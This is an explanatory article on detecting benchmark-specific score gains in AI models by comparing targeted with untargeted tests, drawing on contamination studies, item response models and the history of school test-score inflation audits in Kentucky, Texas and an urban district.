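# Detecting benchmark-specific gains by comparing targeted with untargeted measures

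## What a benchmark-specific gain is

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. SWE-bench, for example, gives the model a real bug report or change request from an open-source software project. The model has to write a patch, and the project's own tests check whether it works. The score is the share of tasks that the model gets right. Customers expect a model that fixes most of these bugs to be good at fixing bugs in general, a wider ability that testing specialists call the construct. This inference matters when companies choose a model. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs in which external benchmark scores had become a routine part of that choice.

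A model's score on a test can rise more than the ability the test is meant to measure. A benchmark-specific gain is the part of a rise on one test that does not carry over to other tests of the same ability. Suppose a new version of a model improves from 60% to 80% on a famous mathematics test, but from 60% to 70% on another mathematics test of the same kind and difficulty. Ten points of the improvement carried over, and the other ten are a benchmark-specific gain. To find such gains, researchers compare a targeted measure (a test that developers have reason to optimize for, usually because they report its score) with an untargeted measure (a test of similar ability that developers could not optimize for or had little reason to).

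Speech recognition offers an unusually clear case because one can check the answers against the audio. VoxPopuli, a standard transcription test, pairs European Parliament recordings with reference transcripts, some of which contain mistakes. In one type of clip, the speaker says "Thank you Mr. President" but the transcript has only "Mr. President". Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, tested 11 open-source models on such clips and found that the highest-scoring ones tended to reproduce the mistaken transcript. Some models could also supply a number that the researchers had silenced in the recording. Such answers raise the benchmark score without reflecting better speech recognition. The behaviour often weakened on new recordings from the same parliament, from June 2026.

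### Which scores developers report

Developers probably run far more tests than they publish. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found 231 different benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 prominent developers released in 2025. A few benchmarks were common, such as AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. But only one developer cited 63.2% of the benchmarks, and 38.5% appeared with a single model. The researchers conclude that the selections serve market positioning more than scientific comparison. They left out model cards, the longer technical documents in which developers often give additional scores, so the full record is somewhat more complete than these figures suggest.

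A developer may leave out a test for innocent reasons. An old benchmark stops separating models once they all score near the maximum, some tests are expensive to run, and others have little to do with what the product is for. A developer can also omit a test because its model did badly, and an outsider usually cannot tell which reason applied. Developers also have strong incentives to focus on the tests people watch. TechTalks' *Why AI benchmarks are broken* (2025) lists bragging rights, the next funding round and the share price among the things that depend on them. Microsoft (2026), in a post for software developers, describes a loop in which scores drive adoption and adoption creates pressure to improve on the benchmarks that matter most. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that the field has a much clearer playbook for raising scores than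 for creating meaningful benchmarks.

### How a score can outrun the ability

The most direct way to produce a benchmark-specific gain is to train on the test questions. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. This can easily happen by accident, because developers train on enormous amounts of internet text and popular benchmarks are online.

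*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), by the GAIR-NLP research group, tested four public base models, which have had initial training on text but not the later training that makes an assistant. The group gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered and then continued with the next questions from the same test, in order and with their answers, though the prompt contained none of them. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a misspelling in the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. When the group marked every recited question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four to last. This adjustment probably removes too much, since a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorized. However,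 the matching rule undercounts recited questions, because it includes only copies in which question and answer both match the original almost character for character.

Contamination can also involve the grading rules. Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets command-line tasks and checks the results with tests that the model does not see. The same group, repeating an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, against 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. In one task, the model has to harmonize a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers prompted it to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the instructions mention none. This example is weaker evidence of contamination because the model could have learned standard vocal ranges from harmony textbooks. The increase from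 1 task to 9 is stronger evidence, though an automatic judge did the counting.

A developer can also train on look-alikes of a benchmark's questions. GSM8K is a collection of school word problems, and a language model can easily write thousands more in the same style. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025), Andrej Karpathy describes teams at the AI laboratories building training environments that closely resemble the benchmarks, and adds: "Training on the test set is a new art form." A model that practises word problems may get better at word problems generally, and the gain will then show on other tests too. Only the part that doesn't carry over is benchmark-specific, but that part can be large. Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues found in controlled experiments that look-alike data can inflate a benchmark score as much as training on the test itself (*Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*).

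A developer can produce a benchmark-specific gain without training on test material, by using the test to choose among versions of a model, as *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) points out. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, each with a long-run accuracy of 70%, and tries them all on a 500-question benchmark. Luck alone moves each score by about two points either way, so the best of the 20 will typically score near 74%. The developer releases that version and reports 74%, but it scores about 70% on a new test. The effect is smaller if the versions tend to miss the same questions, as versions of one model usually do.

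Milder forms of this are ordinary engineering. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's technical report on two of its models, describes how some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps of a late training stage and then declined. The engineers responded by weighting training toward the quickly improving fields first and the slower ones afterwards. Geeky Gadgets' *AI Benchmarks Investigated* recounts a starker case, in which Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 that the public could not get on LM Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes.

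Scores also depend on the prompts and tools around the model. A test of an AI agent (a model that takes actions over many steps) needs a harness, the software that supplies the instructions, tools, time limits and error handling. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the research organization Epoch AI found that changing this software alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. In Nvidia's report, the choice of harness determines which of two models is ahead on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 84.20 with one harness and 64.77 with another, while Nvidia's own model scored 78.91 and 72.35. Better tooling is a real improvement for a customer who gets the same tooling, but it becomes a benchmark-specific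 gain when the developer has fitted it to one test.

Reporting only the favourable results raises the reader's estimate of the model without raising any score, because the reader sees only the lucky or well-prepared scores. Comparison tables add to the effect. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, shows that several companies' launch tables of September 2026 mixed their own fresh runs with figures copied from competitors' announcements and public leaderboards. A new model may then appear in its best configuration beside competing models in older or weaker ones. Some published scores come from tests that nobody else can run. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI announced 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding benchmark, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without disclosing anything about the benchmark's contents.

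### "Benchmaxxing"

By 2026 people commonly called much of this "benchmaxxing". The glossary entry *Benchmaxxed* traces the ending to internet slang such as "looksmaxxing", the obsessive improvement of one's appearance, and Envisioning's *Benchmaxxing* dates the word to 2024. It has since moved from forums into research papers and company blogs. *Benchmaxxing* (2026), by the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, defines it as "optimizing for the benchmark rather than the capability it is meant to measure".

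People disagree about what "benchmaxxing" covers. Thankaraj and colleagues reserve the term for training on synthetic look-alikes that do not include the test set. The GAIR-NLP group also excludes training on test questions, which it proposes to call "benchleaking", but includes tuning a model to a test's answer format and guessing what a grader rewards. Lebryk and colleagues apply the term to any gain that relies on quirks of the benchmark. Nick Heiner (2026), in a conference talk published by AI Engineer, spoke of laboratories "training too hard on benchmarks", and Marie extends the term to harness tuning and the assembly of flattering launch tables. "Benchmark-specific gain" refers only to what happens to the scores and leaves the cause open.

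### Why outsiders look at scores

Of these routes, only training on test questions leaves copies of the test in the training data. Training on look-alike data also leaves evidence there, but a search for shared wording will miss most of it. Mehta (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity*, tested existing detection methods on synthetic data that resembled a benchmark in content but not in wording, and they scored between 0.17 and 0.49, where 1 is perfect detection. Choosing among versions, tuning a harness and publishing selectively leave no trace in the training data.

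Outsiders can rarely search the training data, because most developers do not release it. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) lists detecting contamination without access to the data as an open problem. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes planting known test questions in the training data at random, so that auditors can estimate how much exposure raises a score, but this needs the developer's cooperation. The recitation experiment on the base models did not need that cooperation, but the method works only where outsiders can run the model in a suitably raw form. A model that fails to recite a test may also still have trained on it.

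Almost anyone who can run the model can measure its scores, and a score raised through any of these routes should look too high compared with the model's other results. Dekoninck and colleagues even define contamination by this effect on scores rather than by what the training data contains.

Researchers use four kinds of untargeted measure for the comparison:

- A rebuilt test set is a new set of questions that researchers make by the original procedure, so that it should match the original in content and difficulty.
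- Newly written questions date from after the end of a model's training, so the model cannot have met them there.
- Withheld questions, or a held-out set, are questions that the test's makers keep from developers and from the public.
- Unreported benchmarks are public tests that developers leave out of their announcements and so had less reason to optimize for.

### One gap, two readings

Suppose models A and B both score 80% on a well-known mathematics test. Researchers then write a new test on the same subject, and A scores 75% while B scores 60%. A harder test could explain some of the drop in both scores, but it does not easily explain why B lost 20 points and A lost only 5.

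B's developer may have optimized for the famous test by one or more of the routes above, making about 15 of B's 80 points benchmark-specific. Or the models may differ in ability. If the famous test is mostly algebra and the fresh one has more geometry, B could be A's equal at algebra and worse at geometry. B's 80% would then be valid, and the gap would come from a difference in capability profile, a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task.

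Published scores on two well-known tests can show gaps of this size. Singh's *Fugu vs GLM-5.2 vs Mythos* compiles company figures in which Sakana AI's Fugu and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 are almost level on Terminal-Bench 2.1, at 82.1% and 82.7%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, Fugu leads by 73.7% to 62.1%. Fugu passes each task to whichever of several other models suits it best, so a real difference in strengths is easy to believe. Optimization is also possible, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from these four scores without knowing how similar the tests are and how other models do on both.

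## When a gap between two tests shows optimization

Either optimization or a difference in capability profile could explain the scores of models A and B. Simple algebra shows which explanations a given set of scores can rule out.

### The item response model

Item response models come from educational and psychological testing. They give each test-taker an ability and each task a difficulty, and predict success from the gap between them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applied a simple version to whole benchmarks:

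score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, two units above 88%, and three units above 95%, so each extra unit of ability adds fewer points. If the slope is 2, a model one unit above already scores 88%. The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. It is steep when they are all about equally hard, because a small improvement then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

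Ability has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so Ho and colleagues set the scale by convention, giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5, in its high setting, 2.65, so the formula predicts scores of about 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. They estimated all the other values by finding those that best fit 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This works only because many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks. The researchers dropped any model with scores on three or fewer.

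The classical version of the theory uses right and wrong answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues used average scores because only averages are available for many benchmarks. As a result, they point out, splitting a benchmark in half would double its weight in the estimates. "Ability" here therefore means ability at whatever mix of tests the researchers collected.

The formula is easier to work with in log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 and a score of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Taking log-odds undoes the S-shaped curve:

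log-odds of the score = α(C − D)

An improvement of a given size in ability now adds the same amount wherever the model started.

### Why a real strength looks like targeting

Ho and colleagues describe each AI model's ability with a single number, and they say themselves that this is a simplification. Two more terms allow for a capability profile and for targeting:

log-odds of the score = α(C + S + T − D)

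S is the model's real strength in the test's subject beyond its general ability, and is negative if the subject is a weak spot. T is the gain from targeting. The formula adds S and T, so a model with S = 0.7 and T = 0 gets the same score as a model with S = 0 and T = 0.7. Running the test again or adding more questions of the same kind doesn't separate the two, because it only gives a more precise estimate of their sum.

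A second test helps somewhat. Call the famous test 1 and the new test 2, and suppose both have a slope of 1. Subtracting one log-odds score from the other gives:

gap = (S₁ − S₂) + (T₁ − T₂) + (D₂ − D₁)

Taking the gap between two test scores cancels out general ability, which is the reason for using two tests. But the gap is a single number, the sum of three unknown differences in strength, targeting and difficulty. One model's scores on two tests are not enough to separate them.

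The same problem appears in real data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than the fit by Ho and colleagues predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images. "Optimizes" could mean that Anthropic invested in programming skill generally (S) or that it tuned its models to SWE-bench (T), and the residuals are compatible with both. Ho and colleagues also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which gives some reason to favour S. The main pattern he found after general capability, which he called "Claudiness", was strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. A pattern that broad is hard to produce by tuning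 to one test, although a developer could have tuned to several coding tests at once.

### What each refinement removes

Analysts can correct for a difference in difficulty between the two tests by using reference models, which are other models that take both tests. If the reference models also score lower on the new test than on the famous one, the new test is probably harder, and the analyst can subtract their drop from the suspect model's drop. This calculation is called a difference in differences. ConStat, by Dekoninck and colleagues, includes a difficulty correction of this kind. The remaining gap combines the suspect model's extra strength on the famous test with its extra targeting, both relative to the reference models. All the models need to take the tests under similar conditions, and scores from different sources often don't meet this requirement.

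Comparing gains between two dates removes the effect of anything about the tests that stays fixed. A high correlation between scores on two tests doesn't show that gains on one carried over to the other. Suppose every school gains 20 points on a state test and 5 on an independent one. The schools that were ahead are still ahead on both, so the correlation is as high as before, but 15 points of the gain didn't carry over. Education Week (2003) reported a dispute over this point. A study led by Jay P. Greene had found that schools with high scores on state accountability tests also tended to have high scores on independent tests. Greene argued that the two sets of results would have diverged if teaching to the test were a powerful force. Daniel Koretz, an education professor, rightly replied that the question was whether the gains on the high-stakes tests were meaningful.

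If the second test is in the same domain, S₁ and S₂ are nearly equal, so the capability profile mostly cancels out of the gap. This is the main advantage of rebuilt test sets. But targeting may also raise scores on a closely matched test, and its effect then cancels too.

Converting scores to log-odds corrects part of the ceiling effect. In a logistic model with a slope of 1, the same half unit of extra ability raises one model's score from 50% to 62% but another's only from 90% to 94%. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025; this is Andrew Ho, not Anson Ho of the Epoch AI study) describes the same distortion in schools. American states long reported the percentage of students above a proficiency line, and groups near 50% show larger trends simply because more of their students score close to the line. Ho and Polikoff also warn that gain scores depend on how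 the scale is built, so using gains doesn't remove the scaling problem.

Log-odds don't entirely remove the effect of a test's floor and ceiling. They are calculated as if scores could range from 0% to 100%, but a benchmark with wrong answers in its key may have a real maximum of 95%, and random guessing on four-option questions yields 25%. Log-odds also become very sensitive to luck near the top. On a 100-question test, going from 98 to 99 correct answers raises them by 0.70.

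### A worked example

The table repeats the scores of models A and B and adds three other invented models, which will serve as alternative comparisons.

| Model | Famous test | New test | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (under suspicion) | 80% | 60% | 20 | 0.98 |
| A | 80% | 75% | 5 | 0.29 |
| A much stronger model | 97% | 92% | 5 | 1.03 |
| A weaker model | 64% | 50% | 14 | 0.58 |
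| B's predecessor | 60% | 36% | 24 | 0.98 |

With A as the reference model, the difference in differences is B's 20-point gap minus A's 5-point gap, or 15 points. In log-odds it is 0.98 − 0.29 = 0.69, which corresponds to a doubling of the odds. A's odds of a correct answer were a third higher on the famous test than on the new one (4 to 1 against 3 to 1). If B's had been too, its odds of 1.5 to 1 on the new test would imply 2 to 1 on the famous test, a score of 67%. B scored 80%, so about 13 points look benchmark-specific. If each test has 500 questions, chance would typically move the 15-point figure by about four points either way, so it is a poor explanation for a difference that large.

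This conclusion depends on several assumptions, most obviously that A's drop measures how much harder the new test is. If A had also scored 60% there, the excess would be zero, and the natural explanation would be that the new test is harder.

The conclusion can depend on the scale used to measure the drops. If A is unavailable and the only reference is the much stronger model, which also lost five points, the difference in differences is still 15 points. In log-odds, however, the strong model's drop is 1.03, slightly more than B's, so the evidence against B disappears. The strong model's five-point loss is large in log-odds because its error rate rose from 3% to 8%.

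**Equal slopes.** Now let the only reference be the weaker model, with 64% and 50%. The excess is 0.41 in log-odds, which still looks suspicious. But general ability drops out of the gap only if the two tests have the same slope. If they don't, a more able model will have a different gap from a less able one, even if nobody targeted anything. Rearranging the formula for two tests gives a straight line:

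log-odds on test 1 = r × (log-odds on test 2) + a constant

where r is the ratio of the two slopes. If the famous test is twice as steep as the new one, then r = 2, and a line through the weaker model predicts exactly 80% for B. The excess is zero. One reference model can't reveal the slope ratio. Two determine it, and every further one checks whether the line is any good.

A reference model that scores close to the suspect is useful, as Model A shows. If ability were a single number, two models that tie on one test would also tie on the other, whatever the slopes and difficulties. A and B tie on the famous test but are 15 points apart on the new one, so something other than slope or difficulty must be involved, or else a great deal of luck.

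It matters whether the gap is new. B's predecessor scored 60% on the famous test and 36% on the new one. That is the same drop in log-odds as B's, so by this measure B improved equally on both tests. In percentage points it improved more on the new test, by 24 against 20. An analyst who compared gains would therefore find nothing wrong with B. This developer's models may always have been weak at whatever the new test emphasizes. Or the developer may have already targeted the famous test when it trained the predecessor, in which case comparing gains subtracts the old targeting along with any weakness. If the predecessor had instead scored 60% and 53%, most of the gap would have opened up between the two versions, and a long-standing weakness couldn't explain it.

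**The same capability profile.** Suppose the famous test is 80% algebra and 20% geometry, while the new test is 40% algebra and 60% geometry. If B gets 90% of algebra questions and 40% of geometry questions right, it scores 80% on the famous test and 60% on the new one without any targeting. If A gets 82.5% of the algebra and 70% of the geometry right, it scores 80% and 75%. These are the scores in the table. B's score drops 15 points more than A's entirely because B is better at algebra and much worse at geometry, which is real specialization.

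An analyst with question-level results can test this explanation by scoring the algebra questions separately. If B gets about 90% of the algebra right on both tests, specialization explains the gap. If it gets 90% of the old algebra questions and 65% of the new ones while other models do equally well on both sets, specialization in geometry versus algebra can't explain the gap. A finer difference, such as one between types of algebra, could still explain it, but this becomes less plausible each time the analyst has to divide the subject further.

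The calculation assumed that B was picked in advance. Suppose instead that an analyst ran 40 models, none of them optimized for the benchmark, on a new test with only 50 questions and reported the one with the largest excess. On a test that short, chance alone moves each model's gap by about seven points, so the largest excess among the 40 would typically be around 15 points. Similarly, the model at the top of a leaderboard is there partly because of luck on that test, and it will tend to do less well on the next one. The same kind of drop occurs when a developer releases the best of many versions, so the drop alone is not evidence that the developer trained on the test.

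### Honest gains that carry over only in part

The algebra example raises a problem that education researchers have long studied. A test may track a wider ability very well until people start preparing for it. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) argued in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* that the usual ways of validating a test are inadequate for judging gains once people have reasons to raise the score. Ho and Polikoff similarly argue that validity evidence gathered under low-stakes conditions cannot support using a test for accountability.

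The framework of Koretz and colleagues separates meaningful gains from inflated ones. It becomes concrete if one writes a test score as a weighted sum of performance elements, the separate things that a test-taker has to do well:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is performance on one element, and each w is that element's weight in the test score. The elements include parts of the subject, such as algebra and geometry, and incidental skills, such as coping with a particular answer format. A change in the score is the sum of the changes in performance on the elements, each multiplied by its weight.

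Suppose B's developer improves its algebra from 70% to 90% and leaves its geometry at 40%. On the famous test, where algebra's weight is 0.8, B goes from 64% to 80%, a gain of 16 points. On the new test, where algebra's weight is 0.4, it goes from 52% to 60%, a gain of 8 points. Only half of the gain carried over, though B really improved at algebra and nobody did anything improper.

Whether the 16 points are inflated depends on what people conclude from them, because each use weights the topics differently. A customer whose work is half algebra and half geometry would gain 10 points, from 55% to 65%. For this customer, the famous test overstates the gain by 6 points and the new test understates it by 2. A customer who needs only algebra gains 20 points, more than either test shows. So the untargeted test doesn't measure the true gain either, unless its weights happen to match the use people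 have in mind. Readers of audits can easily make the mistake of treating the second test as the truth and the first as the one to correct.

Koretz and colleagues also used the framework to classify forms of test preparation by their likely effect on the validity of gains. Ho and Polikoff list reallocation, coaching and cheating among the unintended responses to accountability tests. Reallocation here means moving effort toward elements with a high weight on the test and away from others. Coaching can improve elements that matter for the test but not for the conclusion people want to draw, such as familiarity with the format. Cheating raises the score without improving any element. The closest counterparts in AI are, respectively, weighting the training mix toward the benchmark's subjects, tuning to its answer format, and training on its questions.

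An extreme case of unequal weights is material that the test leaves out altogether. The National Academies' *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) describes a test that covers three-quarters of a subject. Teachers spend more time on the tested part and less on the rest, so performance on the untested quarter improves less or declines, and the test doesn't detect this. Education Week (2008) argued that scores can inflate even when everything on the test is worth learning, if people neglect other material that conclusions drawn from the scores also depend on. It also said that inflation requires some predictability in the test's content, format, style or scoring. By this reasoning, public AI benchmarks are unusually exposed, because developers can often read the questions. Koretz (2005) concluded that aligning tests with what schools should teach would not be enough,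 and recommended, among other steps, redesigning tests to limit inflation and using multiple measures.

To apply the framework, an analyst needs to know which elements received extra attention. In schools, the analyst can ask teachers. Koretz and Hamilton (2003) piloted several kinds of survey question for this purpose in *Teachers’ responses to high-stakes testing and the validity of gains*. The most promising kind showed teachers actual items from both the high-stakes test and other tests. Outsiders who study AI models mostly cannot ask developers in this way.

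Scores on individual questions can help here. A question shows differential item functioning when it is easier or harder for one group than for another group of the same overall ability. Koretz and McCaffrey (2005), in *Using IRT DIF methods to evaluate the validity of score gains*, explored whether changes in differential item functioning over time could identify suspect gains. They used eighth-grade mathematics results from 1990 to 2000 in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a low-stakes federal test, for five states with high gains and five with low gains. They compared each state with a reference group of all the other participating states. This applies the reference-model idea to individual questions instead of whole tests.

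*Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome* (2024) proposes a formal check for educational experiments, based on the principle that a real effect generalizes to other tests of the same ability, while an item-specific effect depends on the particular questions. The check compares the average effect over all the questions with a less precise estimate that is less distorted by unusual questions. If the two differ by more than chance allows, the reported effect depends too heavily on the choice of questions. An analyst could use the same approach on a benchmark to detect a model that memorized a minority of the questions. It would be much less helpful if targeting had raised scores on nearly all the questions by a similar amount, since that looks like a general improvement.

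### Optimization that the comparison misses

Targeting one test can also raise scores on the other. Suppose that, without targeting, B would have scored 57% on the famous test and 50% on the new one. Its developer trains it on thousands of questions like those on the famous test, which triples its odds of a correct answer there and raises its score to 80%. Because the new test has a similar style, B's odds there rise by half, which raises its score to 60%. These are the scores in the table, and comparing them with A's shows only a doubling of the odds instead of the actual tripling. If the new test were similar enough for the odds to triple there too, B would score 75% on it, the same as A, and the comparison would show no excess.

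If B learned mathematics from the look-alikes, it deserves its higher score on the new test. But if it learned habits that help on both tests and little else, the new test has the same defect it was meant to expose. This is especially likely when the two tests share authors, answer format and grading rules. A more distant second test would be less vulnerable, but differences in capability profile could then also explain a gap between the scores.

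Contaminated reference models cause a different problem. The comparison with A measures B's targeting minus A's, so if A's developer had practised on the famous test as much as B's, the two lifts would cancel. In a fit like that of Ho and colleagues, widespread targeting would make the benchmark look easier than it is. A developer that hadn't practised on it would then score below the prediction and appear weak in that subject. A difference in differences can therefore suggest that one developer optimized more than others, but it can't show that the industry as a whole did not optimize.

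One remedy is to use reference models that predate the famous test. But these models are usually much weaker, so any difference in slope has a larger effect, and they may score so close to zero on a hard new test that their results contain little information. Ho and colleagues had a related problem with their newest benchmarks. Few models had done well on them, so most scores lay on the flat lower part of the curve, and the researchers suspect they overestimated how hard those benchmarks are.

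Small tests also hide optimization. On a 30-question test, such as a new competition paper, chance moves a model's score by about eight or nine points, enough to conceal most of the 13 points that looked benchmark-specific in B's case. Reducing this variation to two points takes more than 500 questions.

Even when both tests have many questions, a gap between them can reflect a model's real strengths, which vary from test to test. Ho and colleagues found that their formula accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, on average, on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and differences in capability profile are one likely reason it didn't account for more. If real strengths typically move a model's log-odds by 0.5 on any given test, an honest model's gap between one famous test and one new one would typically vary by about 0.7, so B's excess of 0.69 would be ordinary. Adding nine more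 new tests reduces the variation only to about 0.52, because B's real strength on the one famous test still affects the gap. With ten targeted and ten untargeted tests, the variation falls to about 0.22, and an average excess of 0.69 would be very hard to explain as a capability profile, provided that the two groups cover similar subjects. Ho and colleagues used their formula in this way to compare a group of benchmarks that developers report with a group that they don't.

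## School testing: gains on the exam that counts against gains on an audit test

School testing has the longest record of comparing targeted with untargeted tests. Schools have reason to raise their scores on an official exam when newspapers print the results or when the results decide which students move up a grade. Researchers call it score inflation when scores rise by more than the learning they are meant to measure. They look for it with an audit test, a second test whose results have few consequences.

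*The Source of Lake Wobegon* (Phelps, 2010) recounts how the need for a second test became clear in 1987. John Jacob Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, wondered why students there kept scoring above the national average on a commercial test when the state did poorly on other measures. He surveyed the other states and found that elementary students in every state scored above the national average. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional radio town where all the children are above average. Cannell suspected cheating, since school officials could look at the questions beforehand, reuse the same version for years and even score the answers themselves. But the publishers might also have calculated the national average from an outdated sample of students, or students might really have learned more. Scores on the one test could not show which explanation was right.

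### A district that changed its test

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) describes an early audit in a large, poor urban district that the researchers agreed not to name. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until spring 1986 and another with much the same format from 1987. It published each school's results, and people there regarded the test as high-stakes. In 1990, the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. Teachers no longer had a reason to prepare students for the old test, so it could serve as an audit of the new one.

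The table shows the median school's scores in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is the national median for the seventh month of third grade, about when the district tested, and each 0.1 is a month of schooling.

| Subject | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1990 | Old test, 1990 | Lead of the new test in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 6 months |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2 months |
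| Reading | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 | almost none |

The last column uses more recent national norms for the old test, which lower its mathematics scores by a month or two. Without that correction, the comparison would overstate scores on the old test.

In mathematics, the median school's official score dropped from 4.25 to 3.7 when the new test came in, then climbed back to 4.3 within three years. On the old test, however, the students of 1990 were four months behind those of 1986. The most likely explanation is that schools had prepared the earlier students for the old test and the later ones for the new test, so each group looked better on its own exam. The reading scores fit this explanation too. They never recovered on the new test, and in 1990 they were almost the same on both tests.

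Some schools had far larger gaps than the median. In mathematics, five of the 36 scored at least a year lower on the old test, and one scored more than three years lower. Changes in the student population don't explain the overall pattern, because the schools' minority enrolment barely changed on average. About 750 students also took both tests in 1990, which removes differences between groups of students. Their median mathematics score was at the 67th national percentile on the new test and the 51st on the old one.

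The researchers gave other students two further tests. One was a parallel form, a second version of the district's current test with different questions, and scores on it were within two percentile points of the official ones in every subject. The other covered the same content as the district's exam but included open-ended questions and questions with more than one right answer. To allow for the harder formats, the researchers first calibrated this test against the district's exam in two other districts where that exam was not high-stakes. Students in the audited district still scored 15 percentile points, or seven months, lower on it in mathematics, and 7 points, or three months, lower in reading.

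An audit that used only the parallel form would therefore have found nothing wrong. Schools apparently drilled the kind of question on the exam more than particular questions. Only about 135 students took the parallel form in each subject, and they took it a few weeks after the official exam, so practice may have hidden some loss. Still, a rebuilt AI test set is a kind of parallel form, and the result suggests that it would more readily expose memorized questions than tuning to a benchmark's style.

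### State exams against the national assessment

Researchers usually audit statewide gains against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the low-stakes federal test. NAEP tests a sample of students and gives each one only some of the questions, so it can cover more of a subject than an ordinary exam. It produces no scores for individual schools, so teachers have little reason to prepare students for it.

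An early case was Kentucky's exam, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), which rewarded or penalized schools largely according to changes in their scores. Some of it required students to carry out tasks instead of choosing among answers, which might be expected to make coaching harder. White (1997), in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*, reported gains in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools, with the largest in reading and mathematics. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined whether such gains reflected real learning. Brian Jacob's *High Stakes in Chicago*, in Education Next, says researchers found that Kentucky gained substantially more on KIRIS than on NAEP. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996),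 teachers gave test preparation and familiarity much more credit for the first gains than improved knowledge or skills. Teachers' opinions can't show how large the gap was, but teachers had little reason to play down their own success.

The best-known dispute was in Texas, where students had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate from high school, and the results affected evaluations of teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on TAAS with gains on NAEP. It expressed both in standard deviations, dividing the change in the average score by the spread of students' scores. For a sense of scale, third-graders in small classes in Tennessee scored about 0.25 standard deviations higher in reading than those in large classes.

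Fourth-grade reading scores on TAAS, the Texas state exam, rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations between 1994 and 1998, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP, white students gained 0.13 and students of colour gained 0.15, about the same as the rest of the country. Gains on TAAS therefore exceeded those on NAEP by about 0.18 for white students and up to 0.34 for students of colour. In mathematics, Texas fourth-graders beat the national trend on NAEP, gaining 0.25 to 0.43, but they gained even more on TAAS. Eighth-graders made very large gains on TAAS but only slightly more progress than the nation on NAEP.

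The mathematics comparison is weakened by a difference in years, since the NAEP gains run from 1992 to 1996 and the TAAS gains from 1994 to 1998. The reading comparison covers the same four years on both tests. A ceiling effect can't explain the larger gains on TAAS, because it would make them look too small. About 9% of the students in one sample answered 95% of the TAAS mathematics questions correctly, so some of them had no room to improve. Because higher-scoring groups reach the ceiling first, it could explain part of the difference between the tests in the gap between black and white students. That gap shrank on TAAS to about half the gap on NAEP, where it had grown slightly.

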